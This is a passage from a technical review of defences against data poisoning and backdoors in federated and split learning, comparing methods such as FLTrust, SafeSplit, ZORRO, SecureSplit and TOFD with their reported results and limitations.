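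FLTrust does not need an honest majority of clients. *FLTrust* (2020) reports that even under adaptive attacks by a large fraction of the clients, the model was as good as one trained by FedAvg without an attack. This is stronger evidence than most defences have, but those attackers forged their updates instead of poisoning their data. A client that poisons one class can keep a positive cosine similarity with the server's update by training honestly on the other classes.

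The clean data also has to represent the task. In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave the server only 0.01% of the dataset, which for MNIST is about seven images, too few to include every digit. When 90% of the 30 clients were malicious, with seven kinds of attack at once, FLTrust reached 26% accuracy on evenly spread data and 27% on very uneven data. In a separate test with seven attackers and one honest client, FLTrust accepted the client with flipped labels in nine of ten rounds, but never accepted the one that reversed its update. A client counted as accepted if it had any weight, so the result does not show how much influence the label flipper had.

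Jiang and colleagues' own method, FedGuard, reached 96% and 93% in the larger test. The server sends every client the same few examples to include in its training, then measures how confident each returned model is on them. It uses a classifier trained on simulated honest and malicious clients to choose which models to accept. Clients know which examples the server will check, so a malicious client could keep those clean and poison only its own data. The fixed attacks in the experiments did not include this strategy.

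Other methods correct suspicious updates instead of rejecting them. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that pulls each update towards a direction computed from the server's clean data. They report that it withstands very uneven data and many malicious clients better than FLTrust. The method still depends on the clean data. For example, when hospitals train a model together and the clean data leaves out a rare disease, the correction could weaken the update from the only hospital that treats it.

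### Checking features against labels

Someone with access to the raw data can check whether an example's features fit its label. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for cars that learn to recognise false safety messages. The system has no central server, and each car averages its model with those of cars it can reach.

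The attacker takes genuine messages, overwrites their most informative features with extreme values typical of false messages, and keeps the label "benign". The model then learns to accept false messages that contain those values. The defence gives each message labelled benign five suspicion scores:

- how much closer it is to the average malicious message than to the average benign one;
- how many of its features have values in the extreme range of malicious messages;
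- how many of its 11 nearest neighbours carry the label "malicious";
- how large the model's loss is if the label "benign" is correct;
- how many near-identical copies of it exist.

The defence adds the scores with fixed weights, relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and removes some of the rest. In the experiments, it kept the attack's success rate low without reducing accuracy on clean data, even as the number of compromised cars grew.

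The check runs on each car's own data before training, so it can protect an honest car that has received poisoned data, but a malicious car can skip it undetected.

The scores also fit the tested attack closely, since they detect extreme values and near-identical copies, and the attack writes the same extreme values into many messages. An attacker that used milder and more varied values would probably be harder to catch. Sagduyu and colleagues use game theory to model an attacker who knows about the defence, but that attacker can only decide whether to attack, not how.

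### Secure aggregation and privacy noise

Except for the check on raw data, all these defences require the server to examine each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients have the updates 3 and 5 and agree on 100, they send 103 and −95. The server learns only that the sum is 8.

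With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can't compute a median, cluster the clients or calculate trust scores. It could ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client might refuse. It can still test the new global model and notice that it no longer recognises dogs, though it won't know which client was responsible. Cryptography can restore some of the checks but adds overhead. In 2024, for example, Mai, Yan and Pang proposed a system that combines secure aggregation with a comparison against a model trained on trusted data. The server can compute the plain mean from the sum alone, so where Peng and colleagues' conditions hold, secure aggregation does little to weaken its protection against false labels.

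In local differential privacy, each client adds noise to its update before sending it. The updates stay separate, but the noise makes each one unreliable. It ensures that changing one training example changes the probability of any given update by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies three such protocols. In one of them, LDP-FL, a client replaces each parameter with one of two values before sending it to the server. For parameters between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.75, these values are −2.79 and 2.79, and a parameter of 0.5 becomes 2.79 with a probability of about 59%. The errors average out over many reports, but every report has the same length whatever the client's real parameters are, and the server cannot judge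 a client's accuracy from a single report. Wang and colleagues therefore rule out checks on the length or accuracy of individual reports, which leaves rules that compare clients with one another.

Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean gave poor protection against adaptive attackers who had compromised 15% of clients. In two of the protocols, the attackers raised the model's error rate above 60% under Multi-Krum. Under the trimmed mean, they raised it to as much as 90% on MNIST. These attackers forged their updates and could read every honest client's report, so they had far more power than a data poisoner. The two protocols also provided weak privacy, with ε at 13 for MNIST and 85 for CIFAR-10.

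Privacy noise may restrict an attacker who only poisons data more than one who forges updates. In both protocols, a client that follows the rules must clip the gradient of each example, poisoned or not, and add noise to the result. Wang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by skipping these steps. With 2 of 20 clients malicious and plain averaging, a reversed-gradient attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 raised the error rate from 37% to 61% when the attackers clipped and added noise as required, and to 90% when they did not.

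Detection may also work when some noise is added. Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with differential privacy when 25% of clients were malicious and each had poisoned half its examples. It protected the model better than Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME, though again only after ten rounds without an attack.

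## Defences in split learning

A federated server gets one update per client, averaged over all of that client's examples. A split-learning server gets activations for every example, so it can reject a few suspicious examples and keep the rest. It also runs the top model, or the middle layers in the U-shaped version, and can measure how each client changes them. It never receives the inputs, and the design determines which other checks it can run.

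| Design | Labels the server sees | Bottom models the server sees | Comparable updates from several clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split learning | Those the client reports | None | No, clients take turns |
| SplitFed | Those the client reports | All, at the fed server | Yes |
| Vertical | Its own | None | No, clients hold different features |
| U-shaped | None | None | No, clients usually take turns |

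A server that owns the labels can trust them. One that gets them from clients can only check whether they fit the activations.

### When clients take turns

The median and similar rules compare updates that start from the same model. When clients take turns, each one starts where the previous one stopped. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each client moves it halfway to the value its data favours. Two honest clients whose data favours 1 move it from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Their updates are 0.5 and 0.25, even though their data is identical. A poisoner whose data favours −1 then moves the model to −0.125, and the next honest client moves it to 0.4375. That client's update, 0.5625, is the largest of the honest ones because the poisoner left the model further from 1 than it was at the start. The server has no common starting model to which it could add the median of the four updates.

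Late detection is also a problem. Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeSplit* that if the server finds the poisoner only at the end of a round, it would have to throw away the work of every later client, since they all trained on a poisoned model. Repeating the round doesn't help much if another malicious client that was inconspicuous the first time attacks the second time.

### Rolling the model back

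SafeSplit therefore checks the model after every turn. It works on U-shaped split learning:

1. The server stores a copy of its layers after each client's turn and keeps the last N copies, where N is the number of clients.
2. It takes the change each client made and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slow waves and measures how far each client's result lies from its nearest neighbours.
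3. It measures the angles between the stored copies and how quickly these change from turn to turn.
4. A copy passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores. The server returns to the latest copy that passes, and the next client continues from there with the matching client-side layers.

The method assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious. Its rationale is that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so adding one requires an unusually large change. The justification for using low-frequency components is mostly empirical, because the order of neurons in a layer is largely arbitrary, and reordering them would change these components but not the model's behaviour.

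The table gives results in percent, mostly with two malicious clients among ten. GTSRB is a set of traffic signs.

| Data and trigger | Backdoor success, no defence | With SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | With SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars in front of stripes | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
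| Fashion-MNIST, rectangle | 79.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| GTSRB, rectangle | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

Rieger and colleagues also tested an attack that swaps the labels of two classes. SafeSplit reduced the attack's average success rate over all pairs of CIFAR-10 classes from 22.7% to 3.8%, close to the 3.4% that an unpoisoned model produces through ordinary mistakes.

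The tests included attackers who knew the defence. These attackers added a penalty to their training loss to keep the server's layers close to an honest reference, measured by angles, low-frequency components or both. Some also knew the server's current parameters, which a real client would not. The backdoor success rate stayed at 0%. Training the backdoor only into the client's last layers, which the server can't inspect, failed even without a defence.

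With ten clients, only six copies pass each of SafeSplit's scores, so at least four fail even if every client is honest. After 50 rounds without an attack, accuracy was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it. The checking time grows in proportion to the number of clients, and the server must store every copy. For a ResNet-18, each copy has about 11 million parameters, or roughly 45 megabytes at standard precision.

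*SecureSplit*, which proposes a competing defence, got weaker results when it reran SafeSplit. With ten clients, two of them malicious, the backdoor still worked 32% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 23% on MNIST, down from 94% and 92%.

*ZORRO*, which shares several authors with *SafeSplit*, has the clients do the checking, since they can inspect the layers the server never sees. Each client receives three earlier versions of these layers, trains from the recommended one and adds its own version. It scores all four by the total magnitude of the low-frequency components in their updates, drops the worst and recommends the best. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it scored the versions correctly without revealing anything about the parameters.

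The scoring favours new models so that training can progress. It multiplies the newest model's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest model's score by 0.7, and the next client continues from the model with the lowest adjusted score. If the three earlier models score 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest, the oldest model's score is adjusted to 14.3. An unpoisoned new model that scores 14 is adjusted to 9.8, so the next client continues from it. A poisoned one that scores 20 is adjusted to 14, so the next client continues from the model that scored 11.

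ZORRO doesn't need an honest majority, but it needs at least one clean model to start from. On CIFAR-10, it reduced backdoor success from 93.3% to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.0%. On MNIST, backdoor success still averaged 37%, which the paper attributes to one run in which an unpoisoned model happened to assign the attacker's label to inputs containing the trigger. Attackers who disguised their updates with noise, altered the low-frequency components or changed the learning rate achieved at most 6.2% backdoor success on CIFAR-10. The proof takes under ten seconds for a million client-side parameters.

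The proof certifies the scoring but does not cover the data, so if a client trains on false labels, the defence catches it only when the poison makes the client's update large.

### Filtering activations when the server owns the labels

In vertical split learning, the server can compare examples but not clients, because each client holds different features. It receives thousands of examples, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden poisons only a few. A median is therefore useful again, as long as most examples are clean.

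*SecureSplit* combines all clients' activations for each example and compresses the result to two numbers with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together. A polynomial transformation then expands these numbers again, which widens the gap between clean and poisoned examples. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of all the examples and finds the smallest radius around it that contains half of them. It enlarges the radius by a factor of

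1 + 1/(1.5 + σ),

where σ is the variance of the transformed activations, and discards everything outside. With σ = 0.5, the radius grows by half. A larger variance may indicate an attack, so the radius then grows less.

The filter doesn't use the labels, which could be a problem when one class is rare. If 95% of a bank's customers repay their loans, the defaulters may lie far from the centre and the filter could remove many of them. The tests used four image datasets with ten classes of similar size, so they don't cover this case.

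In *ProtoGuard-SL*, the server computes a prototype for each class, which is the coordinate-wise median of the activations with that label. It then lists each example's cosine similarity to every prototype and compares the list with the typical one for the example's class. A picture of a cat, for example, should be very similar to the cat prototype, fairly similar to the dog prototype and not very similar to the truck prototype. The server discards the examples in each class whose lists differ most from the typical list.

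The experiments in both papers used four clients, one of them malicious. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in percent. BadVFL is the attack by Naseri and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Success before | Success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | VILLAIN | 76 | 6 | 84 | 85 |
| SecureSplit | BadVFL | 47 | 4 | 80 | 85 |
| SecureSplit | Adaptive | 79 | 8 | 83 | 87 |
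| ProtoGuard-SL | VILLAIN | 92 | 6 | 80 | 83 |
| ProtoGuard-SL | BadVFL | 89 | 3 | 79 | 84 |

The adaptive attacker knows SecureSplit's median and radius, and searches for the strongest trigger that stays within that radius of the median. With three malicious clients among eight, it succeeded 14% of the time. It adjusts only the trigger's strength, but another attacker could also change the trigger's shape or choose which examples carry it.

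SecureSplit's default trigger strength was 4, which is ten times VILLAIN's default if both papers use the same scale. Stronger triggers are easier to detect, but SecureSplit's filter also kept the attack's success rate below 10% at a strength of 0.5, the weakest tested.

The ProtoGuard-SL results are harder to interpret. In a class with 100 examples, the defence's default setting keeps the 51 most typical and drops 49, even if nobody has poisoned anything. Accuracy rises when the server discards almost half its data, which is odd. With a milder setting that drops 29 of 100, the VILLAIN attack still succeeded 68% of the time, although the attacker had poisoned only 5% of the data.

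A possible explanation is that a clean-label attacker poisons only the target class. If the 5% refers to the whole dataset and there are ten classes of equal size, half of the target class is poisoned, and a filter that removes less than half of each class can't remove all the poison. But the prototype is then the median of a half-poisoned class, so the assumption of a clean majority barely holds there. None of the attacks in the main comparison was designed to evade this filter.

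Neither method needs much computation. *SecureSplit* reports a small increase in total running time, and ProtoGuard-SL needs one cosine for each pair of example and class, plus some medians and sorting.

### Detecting and repairing poison in SplitFed

SplitFed clients supply their own labels, so a defence has to cope with false labels. HealSplit, by Xie and Lyu, treats the activations as points in a graph and connects two points if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. Poisoned examples tend to form tight clusters with few links to the rest of the graph. The server finds these examples with a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links.

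HealSplit then replaces the suspicious activations instead of deleting them. A GAN trained on the activations that passed the test generates substitutes, and a small checking model accepts only those that fit the intended label. Two teacher models train the checking model, one to recognise clean activations and the other to recognise anomalies.

TOFD, which Xie and colleagues introduced partly because HealSplit is computationally expensive, looks at each class separately:

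1. For each client and class, the server summarises the activations by their mean and spread and measures how far this summary lies from the one built up in earlier rounds.
2. It flags clients whose distance is unusually large. If five clients have distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the last gets a score of about 12, far above the usual cut-off of 3 for this kind of test.
3. A flagged client gets a second chance, since its data may merely be unusual. The server accepts it if adding it to the trusted group shifts the group's summary no more than removing some trusted client would.
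4. For clients that fail, the server removes only the outlying examples in the affected class.
5. It trains a separate model on the removed examples and trains the top model to disagree with it, to counter poison that has already entered through the bottom models.

The second step uses a median across clients, so TOFD needs most clients to be honest about each class. It also needs a clean record from earlier rounds.

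The table adds both defences to the MNIST results given earlier, as accuracy in percent with data spread evenly across clients.

| What malicious clients change | 10 clients, no defence | 10 clients, HealSplit | 100 clients, no defence | 100 clients, HealSplit | 100 clients, TOFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10.12 | 96.86 | 10.73 | 91.28 | 92.92 |
| Labels | 79.23 | 96.72 | 60.02 | 67.17 | 92.69 |
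| Activations | 96.90 | 96.75 | 91.87 | 93.59 | 95.35 |
| Bottom-model weights | 44.74 | 95.99 | 18.56 | 91.86 | 93.95 |
| Labels and activations | 64.82 | 93.88 | 43.01 | 49.53 | 83.70 |

HealSplit handled false labels almost perfectly in its own paper but gained only seven points over no defence in the later paper, although Xie and Lyu co-wrote both. The weaker result makes sense because the links in HealSplit's graph depend only on activations, and changing an example's label does not itself change its activation. Training on false labels may later cause the bottom model to produce unusual activations, but these are only an indirect sign of false labels. TOFD groups activations by label, so a dog labelled "cat" is grouped with the cats, where its activation stands out.

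Optimised label flips could be harder for TOFD to detect. The greedy rule of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi favours false labels to which the model already assigns too high a probability, and the relabelled examples may lie close to their false class. Neither paper tested such flips.

Because SplitFed has averaging steps, ordinary robust aggregators also work there to some extent. In the tests with 100 clients, Krum reached 91.96% against poisoned inputs and 89.80% against false labels. TOFD was only one to three points better against these attacks, which can be carried out by changing data alone, but it was much better against forged activations, where Krum reached 77.91%. When clients had uneven data, TOFD reached 89.95% against false labels, compared with 86.44% for Krum and 48.53% without a defence.

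Both papers tested their defences against attackers who adapted to them. Against HealSplit, the attacker made poisoned activations score like clean ones, which noticeably reduced accuracy. Against TOFD, the attacker kept its changes within the range that the second chance allows, and the remaining poison accumulated from round to round. Each defence still did better than its strongest competitors.

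TOFD's main extra computation is training the separate model on the rejected examples. This is small if the server rejects few examples and stops training that model early. HealSplit trains a GAN, two teacher models and a checker in addition to the shared model.

### Returning less of the gradient

All these defences examine what clients send. A server could also limit what clients learn by adding noise to the cut-layer gradient, returning only its largest entries, or returning only the signs. This matters mainly in the vertical setting, where a client without labels uses the gradient to infer them.

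Noise works best against an attacker who sees each example once. Suppose the gradients for two classes have length 1 and point in opposite directions. With noise of standard deviation 1 along that line, a client guesses the label correctly 84% of the time. But if the client sees the same example nine times and the gradient hardly changes, averaging can cut the noise to a third and raise its accuracy to about 99.9%. Averaging also helps an honest client, because the noise in its average gradient over a batch of 100 examples falls to 0.1.

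Compressing the gradients or sending only their signs may hide very little. In the earlier three-class example, the cut-layer gradients were (−0.42, 0.15), (0.58, −0.85) and (1.58, 1.15), so the signs alone are enough to tell the classes apart.

| Correct class | Largest entry only | Signs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.42, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, −0.85) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (1.58, 0) | (1, 1) |

The client can still separate all three classes. Reducing gradients to signs defeats an attack that compares their lengths, as VILLAIN does, because every gradient without a zero entry then has the same length. But it can help an attack that compares directions. The gradient of the other class 2 example, (0.2, −0.8), had a cosine of 0.94 with the class 2 gradient in the table. After the server reduces both to signs, the cosine is 1.

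Replacing gradients with their signs can also hurt honest training. An example that the model already classifies correctly normally has a tiny gradient, but its signs are as large as those of an example the model gets completely wrong.

Naseri and colleagues' attacker infers labels from its own activations, so restricting the gradient would not prevent this inference. Gradient noise disrupted two earlier attacks but hardly affected the cooperative attack on vertical learning.

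*SecureSplit* and *ZORRO* tested noise defences for comparison, but neither added the noise to the cut-layer gradient, so their results are only loosely relevant. In *SecureSplit*, adding noise to the combined activations reduced VILLAIN's success on CIFAR-10 from 76% to 57% and accuracy from 84% to 83%. In *ZORRO*, clipping the models and adding noise to them reduced backdoor success from 80% to 50% and accuracy from 71% to 66%. Neither result shows how much accuracy would fall with a noisy, compressed or sign-only cut-layer gradient.

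Smash poisoning, which shifts activations along an old gradient, could still work if the attacker saw only the signs of that gradient's entries. If the old gradient were (0.5, −1), the attacker would shift its activations along (1, −1). This would raise the loss about 95% as much as a shift of the same length along the full gradient.

An attacker who only flips labels doesn't need to see the gradient. The server computes the top model's gradient from the activation and the false label before it returns anything. In the earlier SplitFed example with one parameter on each side of the cut, one poisoner among five clients therefore halves the top model's average gradient, regardless of what the server hides afterwards.

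Replacing each gradient with its sign would help the bottom model slightly in this example. The poisoner's cut-layer gradient would change from 36 to 1, and each of the four honest clients' gradients from −24 to −1, so the poisoner would cancel 25% of the honest clients' combined gradient instead of 37.5%. A client in U-shaped split learning has even less to lose, because it computes the loss itself.
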